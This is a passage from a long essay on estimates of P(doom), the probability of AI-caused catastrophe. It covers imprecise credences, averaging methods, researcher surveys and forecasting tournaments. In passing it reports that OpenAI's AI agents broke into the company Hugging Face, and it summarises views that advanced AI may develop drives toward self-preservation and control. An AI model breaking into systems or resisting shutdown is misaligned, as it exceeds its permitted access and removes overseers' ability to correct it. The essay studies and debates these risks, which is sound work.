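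The argument for giving a range instead of a single probability starts with cases where the evidence is thin. The philosopher Adam Elga rejects this view but illustrates its appeal in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). He imagines a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to believe that this evidence supports a 34% probability that the next object will be toothpaste rather than 35%, or even 30% rather than 50%.

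The way people compare gambles supports the same view. Suppose someone says their P(doom) is 30%, and can't choose between a prize if doom happens (assuming it is paid early enough to enjoy) and the same prize if they draw a red ball from a bag in which 30 of 100 balls are red. If their credence were precisely 30%, one more red ball should make them prefer the bag. Most people would still be undecided, which makes sense if their credence is a range.

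Axios reports that people inside an AI lab may use even a single figure, such as a 10% P(doom), as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

#### Ngo's 33% for "???"

A comment by AI researcher Richard Ngo on Christiano's list shows where a range can come from. Ngo gave a 60% probability that people would solve alignment before AI took over the world, and 40% that takeover would happen first. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse at 10%. He also had something like "33% Knightian uncertainty", meaning a 33% chance that events wouldn't fit any of his categories.

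The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks that people can calculate from uncertainty that they can't. Knight accepted that people can still make estimates under this kind of uncertainty. Ngo's figures were 31% for doom, 36% for things being fine and 33% for "???". They follow if his other inputs apply to the remaining 67% of futures:

- **Fine:** 0.67 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 36%
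- **Doom:** 0.67 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 31%

Ngo did not say how many of the "???" futures are doomed. If none are, his P(doom) is 31%, and if all are, it is 64%. These futures are like the unseen faces of Lohn's die. Ngo's range has a clear meaning because a reader knows exactly which judgement is missing and can supply it. Someone who thinks half of the unclassified futures end badly gets 47%.

Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, and took this mostly as a sign of how uninformative explicit credences are on this subject. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, he advises people who give a figure to say that it would change if they had a different view of Knightian uncertainty. For example, they might say "90% doom on my inside view", meaning that their own model of the situation implies that figure.

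### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to imprecise credences is that they permit foolish behaviour. He considers two bets on some claim, H, offered one straight after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

Anyone who takes both bets wins $5 whether or not H is true, so turning both down gives up a certain $5. A person with a precise credence never turns both down, because bet A looks bad only to someone who gives H a probability above 60%, and bet B looks bad only to someone who gives it a probability below 40%.

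A person's credence in H might instead range from 10% to 90%. At 10%, bet A gains $12.50 on average and bet B loses $7.50. At 90%, these values are swapped. Each bet is favourable at one end of the range and unfavourable at the other, and the usual rule allows a person to accept or refuse such a bet. They may therefore refuse A, then refuse B, and end up with nothing.

H could also be "alignment is hard", and the bets could be two research programmes, one useful only if alignment is hard and the other only if it is easy. A government whose credence in H ranges from 10% to 90% could reject each programme when considering it separately, even if funding both was sure to do some good.

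Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the person should choose between plans instead of judging each bet as it arrives. Every member of the committee agrees that taking both bets is better than taking neither, so a person who compares plans would not refuse both.

Elga doesn't think that is enough. Once the person has refused bet A, that bet has no effect on what bet B will pay. Someone who was never offered A may refuse B, so it seems odd that a person in the same position should have to accept B because they turned down A. One answer is that by refusing A they settled, for this purpose, on thinking H likely, and should stick to that. But then they are acting like someone with a precise credence above 60%, which concedes a lot to the view that credences should be precise.

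The reply works best when people know what choices are coming, as a government planning a research budget often does, and less well when the choices are a surprise. Either way, Elga's bets are a stronger objection to a rule for acting on imprecise credences than to the idea that thin evidence leaves people with such credences. A minister who hears "10–90%" still needs some rule for choosing between policies when one is better at 10% and another at 90%.

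A range is sometimes precise enough to choose a policy. The philosopher William MacAskill describes the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example 1–40%, and recommends pursuing many different ways of reducing it. If that is the right policy at both 1% and 40%, nobody needs a more exact figure to adopt it.

### Turning a range into one number

People who do want a single figure have to choose a way of averaging, and the choice can matter more than the opinions. Suppose one person puts P(doom) at 1% and another at 50%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 25.5%. The main alternative is the **geometric mean of odds**. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 1% is odds of 1/99 and 50% is odds of 1. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives:

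√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005

Odds of 0.1005 correspond to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or about 9%. The same two opinions have produced 25.5% and 9%.

The geometric means of the probabilities are 7% for doom and 70% for survival, which add up to only 77%. Using odds avoids this inconsistency and gives 9% and 91%.

Applying both methods to the ends of some ranges shows when the choice matters:

| Range | Arithmetic mean of the ends | Geometric mean of odds |
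|---|---|---|
| 10–90% | 50% | 50% |
| 10–25% | 17.5% | 16% |
| 5–50% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 0.1–40% | 20% | 2.5% |

The averaging methods give the same result for 10–90% because that range is symmetrical around 50%. Their results for Carlsmith's range differ eightfold because its lower end is so close to zero. These averages represent what the person believes only if they regard the two ends as equally good guesses. Averaging Aaronson's 5–50% makes no sense because the two ends are answers to different questions.

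The arithmetic mean is right when one person is undecided between the two figures, because it follows from the law of total probability. The geometric mean of odds is more appealing for combining estimates from people who may have separate evidence. Someone who says 1% might know something that rules out most routes to catastrophe, and this method gives such a confident estimate a lot of weight.

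The geometric mean of odds may give too much weight to very low estimates. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. If the first person lowers their figure to 0.01%, the highest figure LeCun would accept, the arithmetic mean only falls to about 25%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to just under 1%. A single estimate of exactly 0% would bring the geometric mean to zero, whatever everyone else thought.

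### Froolow's 1.6%

Froolow's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, used these tools to argue that the usual estimates are too high. It borrowed its method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no sign of aliens. Multiplying best guesses about planets, life and intelligence can suggest that the galaxy should be full of civilisations. Sandberg and his colleagues multiplied ranges instead, and found a substantial chance that ours is the only civilisation in the galaxy.

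Froolow collected people's probabilities for each of Carlsmith's premises, then repeatedly drew a value for each premise and multiplied the values together. He summarised the resulting spread of risks with the geometric mean of odds, which gave about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

The choice of summary was easy to miss. One reader complained that the main text said only "geometric mean", often close to the word "probability", and that only a footnote mentioned odds. Froolow accepted the criticism and also conceded that the effect disappears for someone with little uncertainty about the inputs.

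The more serious objection is that decisions depend on the arithmetic mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The geometric mean of odds is 1.6%, but the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If catastrophe meant the death of all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be about 470 million. Using 1.6% would give about 130 million, because the geometric mean gives little weight to the 50% case, which accounts for most of the expected deaths.

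The comparison with aliens fails because the two calculations use their distributions differently. Sandberg and his colleagues wanted the probability that there are no other civilisations, which depends on the whole shape of the distribution over the number of civilisations. Froolow's calculation produces a distribution over probabilities, and the overall probability of a single event like doom depends only on the average of that distribution.

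When the probabilities of several steps are multiplied, uncertainty about each one doesn't by itself lower the average result. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as if both steps were set at 50%, but their median is only 9%.

The direction of the shift also depends on how the estimator frames the question. If survival requires two successes, as in Soares's argument, the same inputs give a P(doom) of 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%. The average is 75%, again the same as with two 50% chances, but the median is 91%. An estimator who reports medians could therefore make the risk look smaller by listing steps to catastrophe, or larger by listing requirements for survival.

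The spread is still useful, because if most of the danger lies in a minority of possible situations, finding out whether humanity is in one of them could be very valuable. Until someone finds out, 5.9% is the number to act on in the invented case.

### When only the lower end gets published

Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different problem in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He thought people in the effective altruism movement habitually published figures for AI risk that were lower than they or the specialists believed. One example was Karnofsky's 2016 statement that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness".

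Bensinger saw why a writer might give only a lower bound. It is easier to defend, and it may be enough to justify the action the writer recommends. But readers never learn the actual estimate, and they anchor on the lowest number the writer considers reasonable. If every writer does this, the public will get a badly skewed impression of what informed people think, even though each writer may have a good reason.

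Bensinger made a related complaint about 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1–10%. He believed that more than 80% of specialists would put the risk above the top of that range. He argued that the range should be wider if the subject is hard to forecast, and that uncertainty is no reason for optimism.

Carlsmith doubted the 80% figure, which conflicted with what he had heard from researchers outside Bensinger's institute. He agreed that someone deciding what to guard against should pay more attention to the higher estimates. But he wanted to keep that separate from his best guess, which he tried not to bias in either direction, since exaggerating a risk out of caution also misleads people.

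Carlsmith's later estimate of "more than 10%" and Hubinger's estimate are both lower bounds without a central figure, so either of them could have had 11% or 60% in mind. They could have added a best guess in a few more words, as Kokotajlo did.

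## Whether the estimates can be tested

Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, but outliving a deadline can be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, another gives 50%, and ten years pass without that happening. The first person gave this outcome a 90% probability and the second gave it 50%, so it favours the first by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Someone who trusted the two equally at the start should now be about 64% confident that the first had the better estimate.

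Safe years do even less to separate low estimates. They would favor an estimate of 1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1. They count more heavily against very high estimates, favoring 10% over 95% by 18 to 1. If the earlier estimates of 10% and 50% applied to each new decade, it would take five safe decades to favor the 10% estimate by 19 to 1.

If one person forecasts a 10% chance of AI-caused extinction within ten years and another forecasts 50%, extinction would favour the second forecast by 5 to 1, but nobody would be left to score either. This undermines the usual scoring methods, such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. After ten years without extinction, the 10% forecast scores 0.01, the 50% forecast scores 0.25, and a 0% forecast gets a perfect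 0. Forecasting 0% is normally risky because the score is 1 if the event happens. Nobody could record that score after extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about their score would always say 0%.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past events, by reasoning from a model they both trust, or by showing a good record on other forecasts. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. They reissued the essay in 2026 on AI as Normal Technology, with a new preface, because they thought P(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever.

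Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing which past events to compare is always partly a matter of judgement. Using different sets of accident data might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Comparisons are harder to find for political events. No country had ever left the euro when people began forecasting whether Greece would, but Tetlock points out that a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event than a Greek exit was.

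One reply is that an estimator who splits the question into steps only needs past events for each step. Carlsmith used nuclear accidents and human cloning to judge how societies react to a dangerous technology. Past events help with some steps, but none shows how hard it is to control an AI more capable than people, and this difficulty was one of the main things his reviewers disagreed about.

Astronomers have a trusted model for estimating the risk from large asteroids, even though none has hit the Earth in recorded history. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from these how often larger ones should happen, because the same physics applies to asteroids of every size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor note that several researchers have estimated when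 AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. The two consider that assumption far weaker than the physics behind the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

#### How many forecasts it takes to find a good forecaster

The remaining option is to trust people who have forecast other things well. Narayanan and Kapoor think this skill doesn't imply skill at forecasting AI extinction. Few people would believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens will land within a year, even one with an excellent record on elections. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that even a long record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events.

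Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from a thought experiment that systematic exaggeration of rare events is undetectable in practice. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but would need to answer about a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Under the Brier score, F would need about a trillion.

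Those numbers are enormous because F and G answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. F and G would disagree on only 1% of those, so a tester who used only the questions to which G answered "1%" would need about 1,000. A targeted test can therefore detect whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events, though collecting a thousand independent questions about such events, all with known answers, would be a large project. A forecaster who passed would have shown skill only on that kind of event.

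Researchers have also tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it relies on the truth being the easiest answer for forecasters to coordinate on. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that once somebody has published a median estimate of AI risk, a forecaster can stay close to that instead.

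#### Whether the errors lean one way

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules might also push estimates up. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

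The point about who becomes a researcher or forecaster is plausible, but the one about scoring is weaker. According to a note in the essay, the logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, while their "true belief" may be closer to the median. But as with Froolow's calculation, a person's probability for a single event is the mean, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

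#### What follows for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using P(doom) estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download. They argue that a government owes the public an explanation for such restrictions, and they think a guess isn't an explanation. They don't object to the forecasts as academic work, and they think companies may find them useful. They also accept that the evidence could improve in theory. In the 2026 preface, they add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that quantifying forecasts is generally good.

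They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they believe would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and governments should also want policies that do some good if the risk is high.

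Englander's reply defeats the confident claim about restrictions, which is itself an untested forecast about AI and extinction, but not the demand for an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor base that demand on the political principle that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Someone who places the burden on whoever exposes other people to a danger would ask the AI companies for the explanation.

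### What surveys of researchers measure

Surveys can test whether people give similar answers to similar questions, but they can't show whether a P(doom) is right. AI Impacts has asked researchers about extinction from AI in several ways, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares the results from 2022 and 2023. Every version of the question asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one version.

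| Cause named in the question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The survey answers about extinction barely changed in a year that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they aren't just noise. But over the same period, researchers' median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. If researchers estimated the risk of extinction by multiplying the chance that such machines arrive by the chance that they are catastrophic, the earlier date should have raised their estimates slightly, unless they also became more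 optimistic about the danger. The survey can't show whether they became more optimistic or whether they did this multiplication.

In the survey published in September 2026, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024, so they were more than 18 months old when they were published.

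AI Impacts sent that survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. A response rate of about 10% is normal for a survey of this size, but researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. The sample may also be biased in the other direction. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, where the companies building the most advanced AI now publish less, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

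The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked an audience at Harvard a version of the first question before a discussion of the subject. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40% to 60% band. Most of the audience had presumably come because the subject worried or interested them. The organisers had also added a condition about "unimpeded" development and offered bands instead of a blank space for the answer, so the separate effect of each difference is unknown.

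#### How the format changes the answer

Some of the researchers' answers conflict. In the 2024 survey, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for machines able to do every occupation it was 2098. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023, asking for the year by which such machines had a 50% chance of existing gave a date 17 years away, while asking for the probability that they would exist by particular years implied a date 34 years away.

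The largest known effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. The institute asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different formats, and those who first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave far lower estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the largest difference at nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

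The low answers aren't necessarily better. Reading the odds of several very unlikely events may help people express a small probability more accurately, or they may just copy the scale of the examples. But if the format can change an answer by a factor of hundreds of thousands, the graduates can't have had a definite probability in mind beforehand. Examples would probably affect AI researchers less, because they use numbers every day and those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, but nobody has shown how much less.

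#### What an average of guesses is worth

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say policymakers should ignore surveys that report only combined numbers.

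Averaging survey answers partly cancels out people's errors if some guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. It doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, however many people answer, and researchers who read the same papers and work in the same field may well share some. The surveys are still good evidence that serious concern is common among AI researchers and not limited to a few vocal people, whether or not the concern is justified.

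### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 replied. They rated how much they agreed with nine statements and how familiar they were with a list of technical terms.

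The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool they could control. They tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

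The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but his table shows 37% knowing at least a little about it, so at least one figure is wrong. By either figure, most respondents were unfamiliar with an argument central to Carlsmith's reasoning about power.

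Field suggests that better explanations would help, which assumes that people worry because they know the arguments. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about the arguments. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was affiliated with. A better test would be to give the arguments to people who aren't worried, allow plenty of time for debate, and see whether they change their minds.

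### The persuasion tournament

FRI ran something close to that test in late 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists, including AI experts, for several months. Participants wrote out their reasons, tried to persuade one another, and could earn money for doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report these estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

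| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The superforecasters still gave low estimates after months with people who knew the arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments can't fully explain why some people aren't worried. The result was similar when other superforecasters considered Carlsmith's premises.

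Waiting won't settle this disagreement either. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2100, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under the 0.38% estimate as under the 3% estimate. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. This supports the low estimates slightly at most, because predicting what other participants think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

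#### Looking for events that would change minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues then recruited 22 people from opposite ends of the debate to find out what would bring the two sides together. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

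People on two sides can expect a crux, an event that would change their estimates, to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a concerned person puts P(doom) at 20% and gives some warning sign a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. They would move to 30% if it appeared and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic puts P(doom) at 0.12%, gives the sign a 10% chance, and would move to 1% if it appeared and 0.02% if it didn't. The gap, now about 20 points, would fall to 10 if the sign didn't appear and grow to 29 if it did. The sceptic therefore expects an average gap of about 12 points, while the concerned person expects it to stay at nearly 20. If they agreed on the probability of the warning sign, both would expect the average gap to stay the same.

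The real cruxes were much weaker than this invented one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best was expected to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. For a separate project, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and produced 75 near-term questions meant to be informative about AI risk. More questions help only if their answers don't all give the same information.

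The groups in the 2030 study gave much closer estimates for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI will have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute may therefore be about how soon AI could cause harm and how severe that harm could be, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

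### Scoring the questions that have answers

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that this works for progress itself. Events such as AI passing a test or taking over a share of office work happen often enough, and soon enough, for forecasters to build a track record.

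Narayanan even advises a project that collects such forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030 and to assist with 18% of working hours. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts in a few years.

The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also considered a catastrophe in which AI directly kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It did so in May and June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. The paper gives the median expert's probabilities for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical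 tasks.

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose these were the only two scenarios. Someone who accepted the panel's figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If new evidence raised the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the total would be 6.8%. By the end of 2030 they would know which scenario came true, and the total would be either 2% or 10%. But learning that progress was rapid wouldn't show whether 10% was the right figure for that scenario.

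#### Wording the questions

Even near-term forecasts can be hard to score. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, but many people would say that the event the panel had in mind had happened.

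The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also had to correct its account of an earlier question about AI scenarios, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The question was about how panellists would later judge AI progress, not the probability of each scenario. If everyone is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" and 70% will choose "slow", the average answer for "rapid" is 30%, even though everyone may be almost certain that most of the panel won't choose it.

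#### Smaller disasters

Forecasters can also be scored on their predictions of AI-caused harms short of extinction. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters put the chance of such an event by 2031 at no more than 25%.

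The 272 experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues may have expected something much worse. If the 18 risks they put above 10% were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 would be at least 85%. The chance would be much lower if the same conditions tended to cause several catastrophes at once.

The two studies asked different questions. The panel had to imagine one event, while Saeri and colleagues' experts could count losses that build up gradually and harms that have no price, such as the collapse of democracy. They also assumed no new safeguards. If neither these differences nor overlap between the risks explains the gap, one group is badly wrong. People will have good evidence about which one in about five years, much sooner than anyone will learn who was right about extinction.

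The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), the project with AI forecasters that Harford describes, covers a much wider range of disaster sizes. The smallest involve the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and the largest kill 10% of the world's population. The AI forecasters estimate an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe of the largest size by 2050 from any cause, with AI accounting for less than 5%. Because the forecasters are software, the people running the project can ask the same ones about every size of disaster, as often as they like.

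In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The 10% in his title matches the latest median for human researchers, but he warns that the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys. So if AIRO's forecasts match those of a human panel, they may only be repeating the panel's opinion. Scores on forecasts of smaller disasters would be better evidence, provided the events happen after the models' training ends.

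### From the parts to the total

A good record of forecasting disasters that kill a thousand people would be a reason to trust forecasts of disasters that kill two thousand, but ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800,000 times AIRO's smallest death toll. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that anyone can extend a trend that far. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any such trend would describe current systems, whereas people who expect doom mostly expect it from systems that don't exist yet. A superintelligence that resists control might have little in common with a faulty program that crashes a power grid, unlike asteroids of different sizes, which obey the same laws.

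Small disasters can still be informative if they are more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose someone thinks humanity is equally likely to be in a world with a 40% chance of doom or one with a 1% chance, which makes their P(doom) 20.5%. They put the probability of a serious accident by 2035 at 60% in the dangerous world and 40% in the safe one. If the accident happens, their P(doom) rises to 24.4%, and if it doesn't, their P(doom) falls to 16.6%. The estimate moves by only about four points because an accident would be unsurprising in either world.

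Accidents may also change the risk itself. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early disasters to make governments act before anything killed 10% of humanity. On that view, a serious accident is evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it also makes the worst outcomes less likely. A reader would have to judge which effect is larger.

Testing one part of an estimate can increase disagreement about the total. The two people who both estimated 10% would move to 20% and 50% once the technology arrived. Its arrival would make the one who had thought it unlikely somewhat less credible, but neither person's record of predicting arrival dates is much evidence about the danger that remains.

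Participants in the persuasion tournament made forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether those who were accurate about the earlier dates are also accurate about the later ones. A strong correlation would be a reason to give more weight to the best short-range forecasters' estimates for the middle of the century. However, the comparison with 2050 is 24 years away, and it can cover only events that leave survivors to carry it out.

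## Whether declining to give a number avoids accountability

If nobody can check a P(doom) against the outcome, declining to give one may seem like the honest choice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both answered the question without a figure. Popular lists record each of them as ">0%", which excludes only one possible answer. It is easy to suspect evasion, and the suspicion amounts to an argument:

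1. People who build, fund or regulate powerful AI act on some view of how likely a catastrophe is.
2. When they call the risk "real" or "non-zero", listeners can't tell what that view is.
3. A number would let listeners challenge it.
4. People who decline to give a number are therefore avoiding accountability.

### Where the charge comes from

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, comes closest to a full statement of the argument that declining to give a number avoids accountability. One of its headings is "Put our reputation where our mouth is". Its author objects to Kapoor's description of the danger as "not urgent or serious", arguing that this is also a forecast and that anyone who makes it has some model of the future, published or not. When Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI would increase existential risk,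 the author asks by how much.

The post is aimed at critics of P(doom), though, not at people who build AI. The track record its author has in mind also consists of short-range forecasts about AI progress, and such a record doesn't show that giving a probability of extinction makes anyone accountable.

Philip Tetlock's work supports the charge in a similarly limited way. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed early on that many expert forecasters are extremely vague and rarely have to answer for it. Harford gives the example of a warning that Ruritania, an imaginary country, may soon face a currency crisis. The forecaster can never be wrong, because the warning doesn't set a deadline or define "currency crisis". Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait to see whether it happened. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" for forecasts of human extinction.

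The claim that words conceal a speaker's view has better support. The Metaculus post cites Richards Heuer, who asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases and found that they read the same words very differently. The post also describes the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. One magazine wrote that Moscow "probably won't" attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and a broadcaster published an article saying it would not happen. Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% to 45% and then to 70%. Readers could follow those figures and score them after the invasion began on 24 February.

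In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that numerical probabilities are clearer than words, but he doesn't argue that they make people accountable. A space agency might act very differently if people had a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050 instead of a 5% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. Alexander also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply expertise. If a philosopher who has studied religion all her life and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds both say they aren't sure whether God exists, neither has done anything wrong, and a listener who cares how much thought lies behind the answer has to ask. On that view, someone who says "20%" has told people what they believe but hasn't yet justified it.

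The host of the podcast Doom Debates, who regularly asks guests for their P(doom), thinks the answer may carry only about one bit of information, namely whether the guest is between 10% and 90% or very confident one way or the other. That is still more information than the answer "non-zero" gives.

### What Altman, Hassabis and others said

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, Hassabis said he had no number because it "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He found the notion slightly ridiculous, but called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". He said nobody knows what the technology will be able to do, how fast it will take off or how controllable it will be. Given the large possible benefits and harms, he thought the only sensible approach was "to proceed with cautious optimism", with perhaps ten times as much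 research into the risks.

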